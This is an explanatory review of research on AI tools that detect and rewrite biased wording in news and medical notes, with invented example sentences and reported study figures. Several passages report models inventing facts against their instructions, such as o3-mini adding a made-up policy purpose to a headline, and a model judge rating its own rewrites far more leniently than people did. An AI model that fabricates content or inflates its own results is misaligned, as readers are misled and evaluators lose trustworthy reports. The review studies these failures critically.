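Like Madanagopal and Caverlee's neutrality score, the formula does not account for content, so a rewrite can get a better score by leaving information out. The sentences and scores below are invented.

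| Version | Text (all invented) | Judge's score | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The mayor's disgraceful plan will gut the night bus service that 900 hospital workers rely on. | 4 | |
| Faithful rewrite | The mayor's plan will sharply cut the night bus service that 900 hospital workers rely on. | 1.5 | 62.5% |
| Deletion | The mayor has a plan for the night bus service. | 0 | 100% |

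The faithful rewrite still sounds critical because the facts are unflattering, and a judge may mark it down for that. The version that deletes those facts gets full marks even though it tells readers almost nothing.

Radwan and colleagues therefore also report other scores. They compared two models they trained from Alibaba's Qwen family, one with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with about 8 billion. Each processed 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples.

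| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias reduction | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Average fall in the bias score | 1.91 points | 1.94 points |
| Meaning kept, out of 5 | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Quality of the full rewrite, out of 5 | 3.15 | 3.08 |
| Length of rewrite relative to original | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Share of biased words marked | 85% | 71% |
| Quality of single replacements, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.58 |
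| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The length ratios suggest that wholesale deletion is unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller losses. For example, the rewrite of the tax sentence is four words longer than the original but drops the claim that families would suffer.

Radwan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the larger model removes more bias and the smaller one is better at finding and replacing individual phrases. The evidence is stronger for the second claim. The two models' average reductions in bias score differ by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and the paper gives no margin of error. The gap in word marking is 14 percentage points.

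The figures also imply that bias scores fell from a little over 3 to about 1.3 or 1.4 on average. The remaining score could reflect leftover bias, or the judge may rarely give a zero, even to unbiased text. Its scores for BABE's neutral sentences would show which, but the paper does not include them.

The fabrication rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them only as fabricated content. It lists them with the measures for individual phrases, so they may count only phrases that the model claimed to find in the text but that were not there, which software could detect by searching. If so, an invented source such as "commentators" in the full rewrite would not count.

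### What the unbiased controls add

The formula divides by b₀, which should be zero for a neutral text, so the neutral controls need a separate score. According to the leaderboard's description, the model scores 5 if it recognized the text as unbiased and left it unchanged, and 2 if it called the text biased.

The larger model averaged 4.16 on this score with a median of 5, and the smaller one averaged 3.44 with a median of 2. That median means the smaller model failed on at least half of the neutral samples. If the judge gave only 2s and 5s, the larger model raised false alarms on about 28% of neutral samples and the smaller one on about 52%.

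The smaller model's 85% therefore looks less impressive. Some of its advantage in finding biased words probably comes from flagging text too readily, and a newsroom that saw warnings on half of all neutral sentences would soon stop reading the warnings. Because agreement in BABE is low, some of these false alarms will be sentences that a minority of the students also thought biased, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between two models tested on the same sentences.

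### The paper and the leaderboard

The leaderboard covers ten versions of the model and describes a test of 300 samples, half of them biased, compared with 350 samples in the paper. Yet the leaderboard's best model, labeled "Legacy", has the same bias reduction (60.6%) and the same median on the controls (5) as in the paper.

The figure of 300 samples appears to be a mistake, because it doesn't fit the leaderboard's own percentages. The leaderboard reports that the software could read 99.4% of the Legacy model's outputs. Out of 300, 298 readable outputs would be 99.3% and 299 would be 99.7%, but 348 out of 350 would be 99.4%. The weakest model's 80.9% also fits 350 samples (283 outputs) but not 300. The leaderboard and the paper therefore probably report the same test.

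The model names are also confusing. The paper calls its larger model Qwen3-8B UnBias-Plus. The leaderboard gives that name to an "original" model, which has a median of only 2 on the controls, but the paper's figures are for Legacy, the version the software uses by default. Someone who downloaded the original because of the paper's results would get many more false alarms.

The newer versions show the same trade-off. They mark more of the biased words than Legacy does, but the best of the new 8-billion-parameter models reduces bias by 57.0%, and the one with the lowest fabrication rate (2.9%) reduces it by 54.3%. Six of the ten models have a median of 2 on the controls.

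### What professional editors found

A language model produced all the quality scores above. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) had news editors judge quality instead. The editors belonged to a team from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Australia's ABC News and ARIJ, a network for investigative reporters in the Arab world. The team was building its own AI editing tool.

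The researchers drew 50 biased sentences from BABE and had four models rewrite each one. They used three chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and T5, an older text model that they had trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. The prompt was to write an unbiased sentence with the same meaning. One editor graded each rewrite from 1 to 3 on five criteria, checking facts where necessary, and a second editor reviewed the grades. The table shows the share of rewrites with the top grade.

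| Criterion | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias left | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| All facts still present | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Meaning preserved | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Correct grammar | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| No needless changes of style | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

T5, which had been trained on Wikipedia's short corrections, corrected little of the bias but also did little damage to the sentences. The chatbots removed most of the bias, but the editors judged that they lost facts in well over half of the sentences and changed the style of nearly all of them. ChatGPT preserved the writer's style in one sentence out of 50. When GPT-4 lost information, the loss was usually partial. The editors found the meaning completely changed in 6% of its rewrites, compared with 34% for Llama 2.

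One sentence reported that state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to take refugees. GPT-4 rewrote it to say that most officials had chosen to accept refugees, and Schlicht and colleagues judged that this changed both the facts and the context. Most obviously, the rewrite omits that the decision surprised the administration, which is a large part of what made it news. In another sentence, GPT-4 changed "the ultimate power of force" that comes with carrying a gun to "a significant level of potential force", even though the original phrase is emphatic but not biased against anyone.

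Llama 2 changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but was not in the original sentence, so it presumably came from the model's training data. An editor would have to check each such addition, because a false title would look the same.

These grades are much harsher than those of the readers who compared GPT-4's Wikipedia edits with human editors' edits and did not mind the extra changes. The request for minimal edits in the Wikipedia comparison explains part of the difference, and the news editors also checked facts.

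Schlicht and colleagues then had the three chatbots grade the rewrites with the same checklist. The chatbots' agreement with the editors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.05 to 0.20, where 0 again means chance. The highest kappa on whether bias remained was GPT-4's 0.11, and no model scored above 0.03 on whether the facts were intact. The chatbots tended to give top grades for preserved facts where the editors gave low ones. The kappa of 0 for grammar is weaker evidence of poor grading, because a grader who gives every rewrite the same mark scores 0 even if most of the marks are right.

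The study is small, and its models date from 2023 or earlier, so its percentages don't describe current models. Newer models follow instructions such as "change only the biased words" far more reliably. But no one appears to have repeated the test with professional editors, and the closest later study used ordinary readers.

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and asked six people to rate the originals and the edited versions without knowing which was which. They told GPT-4o to act as an editor at a publishing company and did not mention bias. The edits tended to make articles more neutral whichever way they leaned, and the researchers worry that this includes articles that had given affected minorities a voice. They also report that editing made articles seem more factual, and that readers found politely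 worded articles more believable whether or not the content deserved it.

The study had only six readers, so these results are hypotheses more than findings. Of the ten shifts it reports for edited articles, only the move of left-leaning articles toward the center was statistically significant. The worry about believability still applies to the tax example, where "commentators have noted" is calmer than "everyone knows" but more misleading.

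### Crime reports: people and a model judge the same rewrites

In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests. They collected more than 30,000 crime articles published from 2013 to 2023 by CNN, the Daily Beast, Fox News, Newsweek and the Washington Times, and split them into 552,883 paragraphs. Six models rated the bias of each paragraph as 0 (negligible), 1 (moderate) or 2 (extreme). The prompt limited the ratings to bias against racial or religious groups.

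Five online annotators then rated each paragraph in a validation sample. GPT-4o mini gave the same score as the majority 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, as happens when one answer is much more common than the others. The agreement is therefore better than chance, but less impressive than 92.5% suggests. The annotators also saw the model's score and reasons before giving their own, which may have made their answers closer to the model's.

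For the rewriting task, GPT-4o mini revised the paragraphs flagged as biased. The abstract calls this process iterative, and *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a study of partisan readers, repeats the description. The method that Kuo and colleagues set out is not a loop, though. They used three prompts of increasing severity and compared the results:

- The first prompt removes racial bias from the journalist's own wording.
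- The second also covers quotations and cited headlines, which the model must paraphrase without the biased language.
- The third adds abstract wording. In place of racial slurs toward a named group, the model should write that "the individual made inappropriate comments", and it should play down motives that involve prejudice.

Human annotators and GPT-4o mini both rated the rewrites. The table shows how many of the biased paragraphs they considered free of bias afterward.

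| | Moderate bias, people | Moderate bias, model | Extreme bias, people | Extreme bias, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 55.2% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| Second prompt | 55.4% | 84.8% | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| Third prompt | 56.4% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

All three prompts lowered the average bias rating, whether people or the model did the rating. But the model rated the rewrites far more leniently than people did. It was also judging its own rewrites by its own idea of bias, which is the circularity Islam identified. UnBias-Plus uses a different rewriter but the same judge, GPT-4o mini, so its 60% reduction in bias may be overstated, although the two tests define bias differently and use different prompts. Detoxification researchers dealt with this problem by training a judge on human ratings, but nobody has reported doing so for UnBias-Plus.

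Based on the model judge's ratings, the success rate on extreme bias rose from 72.0% with the second prompt to 86.4% with the third. Based on people's ratings, it barely changed, from 44.2% to 44.8%. The third prompt's extra abstraction also took the rewrites further from the original meaning. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated the second prompt's rewrites closest in meaning to the originals, at 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the third's.

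The harm could be much greater in a single story. Suppose a man shouts an anti-Muslim slur and then hits a shopkeeper. A model following the third prompt would write that he made inappropriate comments and hit someone. The slur is the evidence that this was a hate crime, and removing it shields the attacker and hides from Muslim readers that he attacked a Muslim for being Muslim. This overcorrection follows from the instruction, so a model that follows instructions better would make it more consistently. Kuo and colleagues defend the choice by assuming that users are sensitive to biased language of any origin. That assumption may justify a filter that readers switch on for themselves, but not a correction before publication.

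The legal news service Law360 made an AI bias check compulsory for every story in May 2025, according to a Nieman Lab report cited in Roush (2025), *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*. *Take Action*, a campaign page by the labor federation NYC CLC, complains that the checker frequently flags quotes from sources and court filings. The federation was campaigning against the policy and gives no counts. The complaint is plausible, though, because legal reporting consists largely of what one side alleges about the other, and the same confusion between a writer's opinion and a reported one appeared in the Wikipedia tests.

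### What the article leaves out

The tests so far concern wording, but a story can also mislead by omitting facts. Suppose the police had confirmed that a man they shot was unarmed, but a reporter left that out and wrote, "Police shot a 34-year-old man on Elm Street on Sunday after he ran from officers." The sentence contains no loaded words, so UnBias-Plus should return it unchanged and would earn a perfect score on the controls for doing so.

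A rewriter that sees only the article could add "unarmed" only by guessing or by recalling other coverage, as Llama 2 did with the judge's title. Kuo and colleagues list the omission of critical information among the signals their models should look for, but the models read one paragraph at a time, so a fact that seemed missing might have been in the next one.

Spinde and colleagues deliberately limited BABE to word choice and excluded omission, so tools trained on it have the same limit. *AutoJourn* (2026) presents a system that generates news from several perspectives, which might add facts that a single account lacks. The system then checks each sentence for bias with a detector trained on BABE, but this check can't show whether the finished story is complete.

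The facts a story includes can also slant it. Earlier researchers, cited by Spinde and colleagues, use the term informational bias for tangential or speculative details that sway opinion about someone. For example, a report on a parking dispute might mention that one driver once went bankrupt. That detail may be true and neutrally worded, and UnBias-Plus is instructed to preserve all factual content. A model allowed to delete it would have to judge whether it is relevant to the story, which is a different kind of editorial decision from replacing the word "reckless".

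Researchers find omissions by comparing articles about the same event. In *What's in the News?*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) propose a method that examines together which facts outlets include, which they omit and which sources they choose, partly by tracing text that articles share. They illustrate the method with an example but do not test it. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) notes that little research addresses this problem. An earlier tool showed readers articles that covered different aspects of a topic, but not which aspects each newspaper left out.

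Outlets also frame the news by choosing which stories to run, as Sobhy measured in French headlines. Detecting this requires an even wider view of their coverage. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to label major publishers' daily output and compares how much attention each gives to different topics. The comparison can show that one outlet runs twice as many crime stories as another, but not which number is right. It also misses any subject that all the outlets ignore.

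*NewsLens* (2026) tries to address that last case. Its system has language models produce a progressive and a conservative framing of a story, then lists what each leaves out and what both leave out. For articles about Kashmir, both framings regularly left out independent verification of casualty figures and the prospects for a lasting diplomatic settlement. The evaluation is small and uses articles the researchers collected by hand, and the list depends on the model's predictions of what such a story would contain. If nobody had verified the casualty figures, the articles could not have reported a verification. An honest correction could say that the figures were unverified, but only after a reporter had confirmed this.

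## Partisan headlines: rewrites tested on readers

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Faisal Feroz and Jonas Kunst tested whether readers who distrust a news outlet would trust it more if its headlines were corrected. The editors and model judges in the news tests graded the text of rewrites, so their grades couldn't be used to tell how such readers would react. Feroz and Kunst ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They used headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write the corrected versions.

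### Ten headlines and two prompts

On April 26, 2025, Feroz and Kunst collected 20 recent MSNBC opinion pieces about US news and asked 121 conservatives how trustworthy each headline was. They kept the ten with the lowest ratings, which averaged between 3.4 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The same kind of rewrite would probably improve milder headlines less, since those have less room for improvement.

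Each item was a headline with a one-sentence description, which is all many people read. The researchers cite an analysis of Twitter which estimated that nobody clicked on 59% of shared links.

Both prompts prohibited adding, deleting or reordering facts. The model had to keep legitimate criticism and reduce only its emotional intensity, normally with no more than two edits per sentence. It also had to make clear whether an outcome was good or bad, for example by writing "negatively impact" instead of "impact".

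The first prompt allowed the model only to replace emotionally charged words with milder synonyms. The second let it rephrase whole sentences and instructed it to use wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style".

### Milder synonyms had no measurable effect

In Study 1, 176 Republicans each read all ten headlines, which gave 1,760 trials. Each participant saw either the original or the rewrite of each headline, chosen at random. They rated each headline from 1 to 7 on how trustworthy it was, how fully it told the story, and how open they would be to considering the writer's perspective.

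None of the three ratings changed significantly. Trust rose by 0.05 points, openness rose by 0.04, and completeness fell by 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for trust ran from −0.07 to 0.17, so the rewrites probably increased trust very little, if at all. Participants who were more familiar with a topic trusted headlines about it more, by 0.87 points per standard deviation of familiarity.

A separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated anti-conservative bias at 63.1 for the originals and 59.4 for the rewrites, a small but statistically significant drop. Ratings from the readers in the experiment, who saw only one version of each headline, showed no significant drop. People may therefore notice a difference when they compare two versions directly, even if it has no detectable effect when they read only one. The same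 may be true of other side-by-side tests, including the one in which readers preferred GPT-4's edits of Wikipedia sentences.

Another 87 conservatives checked whether the rewrites had changed any facts. In 24% of their judgments, they reported that the rewrite had added, removed or changed a factual claim, which is a lot for a model that could only swap synonyms. Some of these reports may be noise, but the researchers give no comparison figure for identical or human-edited pairs that would show how much.

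### Reframing raised trust

In Study 2, run in July 2025, Feroz and Kunst tested the second prompt on the same ten headlines with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Conservatives rated the reframed headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.15 points more complete than the originals. They also rated the reframed headlines 0.34 points less biased against conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 6. Openness to the writer's perspective rose by 0.19 points across both groups.

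These gains are modest. Adding 0.37 to the averages from the initial selection would leave most of the headlines near the middle of the trust scale.

Liberal readers' ratings give no sign that they found the reframed headlines watered down. They trusted these headlines slightly more than the originals, by 0.16 points, and saw no more bias against liberals in them. They also did not rate them as significantly less complete.

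The researchers conclude that the depth of the edit is decisive, because readers react more to how an issue is presented than to individual words. That is plausible, but the second prompt both allowed deeper edits and asked for a conservative style. Conservatives may have trusted the rewrites because the edits removed a slant or because the new wording sounded more like their own side. A third version, with equally deep edits in a neutral style, would help separate these explanations.

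The deeper edits also changed more facts. Conservative raters reported a changed factual claim in 38.1% of judgments. The researchers argue that these changes do not explain the results, because the effects stayed the same after controlling for people's ratings of how similar in meaning the two versions of each headline were. But both versions share the same rating, so controlling for it could hardly change the estimated difference between them. It would be better to check whether trust rose most for the headlines whose meaning changed most.

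### One headline in three versions

One of the ten opinion pieces attacked an executive order that President Trump had signed three days before the researchers collected it.

| Version | Headline | What the description adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | The White House wants to make it "easier for businesses to discriminate" in hiring |
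| Study 1 | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | The same accusation, with "targeting" changed to "aiming at" |
| Study 2 | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" | The White House intends to "simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discriminatory practices |

The order concerns disparate-impact liability. Under this legal doctrine, an employer can be liable for a rule that treats everyone alike but shuts out far more members of one group, even if nobody intended that result. The Federal Register's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) sets a policy of eliminating the doctrine's use as far as possible. Trump also directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include the doctrine.

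The Study 1 version undercorrects because it keeps the whole accusation in slightly clumsier words. It also introduces an error by presenting the order as criticism, when the order changes what federal agencies do. Feroz and Kunst say this version fully preserves the original's content, which is too generous.

The original headline is slanted because "license" suggests legal permission, which the order cannot give. Dorf on Law's *Wait, Can He Actually Do That?* (2025) explains that the employment section of the Civil Rights Act expressly recognizes disparate-impact liability, and that an executive order cannot repeal a statute. That recognition also makes "attack on the Civil Rights Act" easier to defend, since Trump told agencies to hold back on enforcing part of that law.

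People disagree about whether the order will increase discrimination. Civil rights lawyers argue that it will make discrimination harder to eliminate, according to Axios' *The latest blow to civil rights in the workplace* (2025). In WORLD's *Trump chips away at “disparate impact” policy*, GianCarlo Canaparo of the conservative Heritage Foundation argues that the doctrine itself can force employers to discriminate intentionally to avoid unequal results. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), makes a similar argument.

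This dispute is the best reason for writing "viewed as permitting". The original presents a contested judgment as fact, and the new wording marks it as an opinion. A Wikipedia editor made a similar correction by changing "exposed as" to "described as" in the sentence about John McCain. The rewrite may also keep a conservative reader from dismissing the piece at once.

But the headline comes from an opinion page, where readers expect the writer's own judgment. "Viewed as" overcorrects by replacing that judgment with a report of what unnamed people think. Readers can't tell whether those people are one columnist or most civil rights lawyers. Axios could attribute the view to lawyers because its reporter had covered the story, but o3-mini had only the headline and description.

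A critic could also accuse the Study 2 version of false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when one has much better support. The critic would say that it pairs a serious accusation with a harmless official purpose and so makes the accusation look like one opinion among others. Critics have long made this complaint about neutral journalism. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes it in connection with the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 American rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues.

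The charge is only partly convincing here. Disagreement about the order is partly about values, including whether unequal results without intent should count as discrimination, so reporting both sides' arguments would be fair. But the rewrite does not report the administration's argument. Feroz and Kunst call simplifying hiring regulations the policy's "stated purpose", but the order never mentions it. Its stated aims are equal treatment and hiring on merit. The original headline and description do not mention simplification either, so o3-mini made it up, against its instructions.

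"Viewed as permitting" therefore corrects one slant but loses the writer's stance. "Simplify hiring regulations" adds a new slant by inventing a purpose that makes the order sound like a reduction in paperwork. That purpose also misrepresents the administration's supporters, whose argument about merit is missing.

A better correction would depend on where the headline appears. These two are invented:

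- For an opinion page: "Trump's order on civil rights enforcement will make discrimination easier"
- For a news page: "Trump tells agencies to pull back on disparate-impact cases; civil rights lawyers say bias will be harder to root out"

The first rewrite drops "license" and "attack" but keeps the writer's argument. A model could write the second only if it had the order and some reporting on it.

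### Simulated readers predicted effects that people did not show

Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with simulated readers. They gave o3-mini the profile of each human participant, including age, gender, race, trust in the media, political identification and familiarity with each headline, and asked it to answer as that person would. Each simulated reader saw the same versions of the headlines as the matching person.

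The table compares the changes in ratings after rewriting, for conservatives only. The human figures for Study 2 differ slightly from those above because they come from an analysis that combined people and simulated readers.

| Rating | Study 1, people | Study 1, simulated | Study 2, people | Study 2, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
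| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The researchers also ran the simulations with five more OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. For Study 1, all six models predicted a significant improvement on every rating, although people had shown none. For Study 2, GPT-5, the newest of the six, overestimated the effects the most on three of the four ratings. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3 also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur.

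The models were also wrong about who would respond. In Study 2, rewriting raised trust most among people who distrusted the media, but all six models predicted the largest gains among people who identified most strongly with their political side. In Study 1, o3-mini's simulated readers gave almost no weight to familiarity with the topic (0.03 points, compared with 0.87 for people).

If MSNBC had used o3-mini both to write the milder headlines and to simulate the readers who tested them, the rewrites would have passed the test despite having no benefit for real readers. The result would also have looked very reliable, because the confidence interval for the simulated gain in trust ran from 0.23 to 0.32, much narrower than the one for real readers. Adding more simulated readers would narrow the interval further, but it would only give a more precise estimate of how the model predicts readers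 will respond.

All six models made the mistake, so a second model would not have caught it. The problem is therefore broader than a model favoring its own text. Models from the same company may share a tendency to misjudge how much word choice matters to readers. The researchers tested only OpenAI models, and the company has released newer ones since.

Rating a text and predicting its effect are also separate tasks. o3-mini may have been right that its synonyms were milder, as the side-by-side raters thought, but wrong that they would affect readers. A publisher needs evidence on both points, as well as a fact-check, because no rater, human or simulated, was asked whether the White House had really set out to simplify anything.

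Simulated readers might still help to choose which rewrites to test on people. They correctly predicted that reframing would work better than swapping synonyms and that conservatives would respond more than liberals. Two experiments on ten headlines are too few to show how reliable such rankings are.

### Equal approval from both sides

Feroz and Kunst mainly counted a rewrite as successful if it won more trust from the other side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), by Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a standard that gives both sides equal weight. It defines the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one with "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side approve of it, and at the same rate. People approve of an answer if they say it fairly represents their view among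 others, even if they don't agree with it. Stray describes the idea as a way to put numbers on Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. If P is the set of answers that remain, the neutral one is

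y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

In words, it is the answer in P with the smallest gap between the two sides. The approval figures below for possible headlines about the executive order are invented.

| Headline | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the accusation as fact | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Attributes the accusation to civil rights lawyers | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
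| Gives both sides' arguments | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "Trump signs new order" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The third headline wins. The last headline has no gap, but it drops out in the first step because the third beats it with both groups.

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, using answers to questions from the discussion site Reddit. They sorted participants by their position on each issue, not by party. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored only slightly higher among people who agreed with them, at 0.74 and 0.75. Balanced answers came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues.

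Without special instructions, GPT-5.4's answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, so just asking a model to be neutral may introduce a slant. Grok's answers scored almost equally, at 0.61 and 0.60, but another answer beat them on 19 of the 20 issues, so, as with "Trump signs new order", equal scores alone did not make the answers good.

People seldom disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they were more likely to complain of false balance. One participant objected to the answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

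Stray's standard is harder to apply to the Civil Rights Act headline. A headline has no room for a paragraph from each side, and Feroz and Kunst did not ask readers whether it fairly represented their views. Their nearest measure is trust. Across the ten headlines, both groups trusted the reframed versions more, so the reframed versions beat the originals if trust stands in for approval. But at least one of them contains an invented purpose, and readers who don't know what is in the order have no reason to object to it.

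Asking Stray's question might have revealed the error, because a supporter who knew the administration's case would probably say that "simplify hiring regulations" does not represent it fairly. The standard therefore depends on raters who know the issue well enough to recognize a poor version of their own argument.

Equal approval is also a better goal for news than for opinion. Stray and colleagues do not want every AI system to be neutral, and they see a place for AI built for advocacy. A columnist who accuses the president of enabling discrimination isn't seeking equal approval, and a rewrite that achieved it would probably remove the accusation.

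Surveying both sides about every rewrite would be expensive, so Stray suggests training a model to predict their approval. The simulated readers of MSNBC headlines show the danger of relying on a model that has only been instructed whom to imitate. Stray and colleagues propose first checking simulated respondents against the team's survey results. This is more promising, though a model that passes the check on 20 familiar issues could still fail on a new one.

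### When one side is factually wrong

Equal approval works worst as a criterion when the groups disagree about a fact. In this example, both the headlines and the approval figures are invented. "Childhood vaccines do not cause autism, large studies find" gets 0.90 approval from people who accept the evidence and 0.10 from people who reject it. "Parents and scientists disagree over vaccines and autism" gets 0.55 from each group. Neither headline has higher approval in both groups, so both stay in P, and the formula selects the second because its approval gap is zero.

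The second headline is a clear example of false balance because it suggests that the question is open. Every word of it could still be true, since some parents do disagree with scientists.

Stray discusses a simpler case, the shape of the earth. He thinks hedging such a well-supported fact in every answer would be tiresome. But for a user who believes the earth is flat, he would include the best arguments for that view, hoping that the user finds the case for a round earth more convincing. In general, he would include a position, even a false one, if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people.

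Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, and they limit their test to policy questions that depend on values. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments, which should push answers toward accuracy, but they leave this for future research. That expectation is doubtful for the vaccine headlines, because objections from people who reject the evidence lower a headline's score just as much as objections from people who accept it. Accuracy therefore raises the score only if both sides care about it and can recognize it.

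Checking the facts separately would avoid much of this problem. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research proposal, lists telling the truth and trust across political divisions as separate goals. An editor could apply them in that order, first rejecting inaccurate or misleading versions, then using equal approval only to choose among the rest. The fact check would remove the second vaccine headline and the invented purpose in the Civil Rights Act rewrite.

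People would still have to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and those decisions can be contested too. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. The check is still worth doing. Feroz and Kunst did not select their headlines for accuracy, and they warn that the same method could make readers more receptive to false claims, so they recommend reframing only content that someone has already verified.

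## Medical notes: rewrites tested by the decisions that follow

Feroz and Kunst asked readers how much they trusted a rewritten headline. Medical notes allow a more practical test, because the next clinician to read one has to choose a treatment. If a demeaning note leads to less treatment than a respectful note about the same patient, a successful rewrite should undo that difference. Huang and colleagues tried this test with language models in place of clinicians.

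### Doubt, blame and maligning

Stigmatizing language in a medical record makes a patient seem untruthful, irresponsible or unpleasant. Huang and colleagues divide it into three types and give paired examples, one of which mentions diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid.

| Type | What the wording does | Stigmatizing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Questions whether the patient's symptoms or history are true | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
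| Blame | Puts missed treatment or poor results down to personal failings | "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy" | Could not always take his diuretics because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
| Maligning | Describes the patient in demeaning or stereotyped terms | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | Believes, after doing some research himself, that he may have fibromyalgia |

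The quotation marks around "trouble" make the patient's reason sound like an excuse, and "decided" makes a question about a diagnosis sound foolish, though none of these phrases contains an obvious insult. Verbs can also imply blame, as they did in the crime reports. In one stigmatizing note, a patient "failed to start" a therapy, while in the neutral note he "has not started" it.

Such wording affects how people treat patients. *Beyond Words* (Wilfand and Grubbs, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students and resident physicians read about a fictional man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The stigmatizing version of his note led to more negative attitudes and less pain medication than the neutral version. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson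 and colleagues, 2025), 366 medical students chose treatment for a fictional patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read stigmatizing wording chose less effective treatment, but the effect was small, with wording accounting for 1.3% of the variation in their decisions.

The patients in both experiments were fictional, so the results don't show how often wording changes real care. Two other findings suggest that the effect could accumulate. Medical Economics reports on a study that found credibility-undermining language in only 0.82% of notes, but with 29% higher odds in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. Phrases can also be carried into later notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites research showing that clinicians type only 18% of the text in inpatient progress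 notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest.

### Nine models choose a treatment

Huang and colleagues chose four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing ones, seven of each type, and kept vital signs and laboratory results the same.

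Each condition had 15 versions of the note. One was neutral, five contained a mixture of 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 stigmatizing items, and nine contained 1, 4 or 7 items of a single type. The researchers produced 128 variants of every version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so for those notes the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race by mentioning a partner. Each of the nine models was tested on 1,920 notes per condition. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Llama 4 and five Chinese models.

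After reading a note, the model chose one of four treatment options.

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a painkiller that is not an opioid | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, with knee pain | Continue the current plan | Order an MRI scan, or refer to a surgeon | Do both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Do all three |
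| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for changes at work | Do all three |

The effect of the wording is the difference between two average scores:

Δ = S(stigmatizing note) − S(neutral note)

In an invented example, a model that averages 70 points on the neutral notes and 50 on the stigmatizing ones has a Δ of −20. A lower score means less treatment, or less of what the patient asked for, but not always worse care. Some knee pain does not need an MRI scan, and 4 mg of intravenous hydromorphone is a large dose. The test therefore shows that wording influenced the choice, but it does not establish that the higher-scoring choice was correct.

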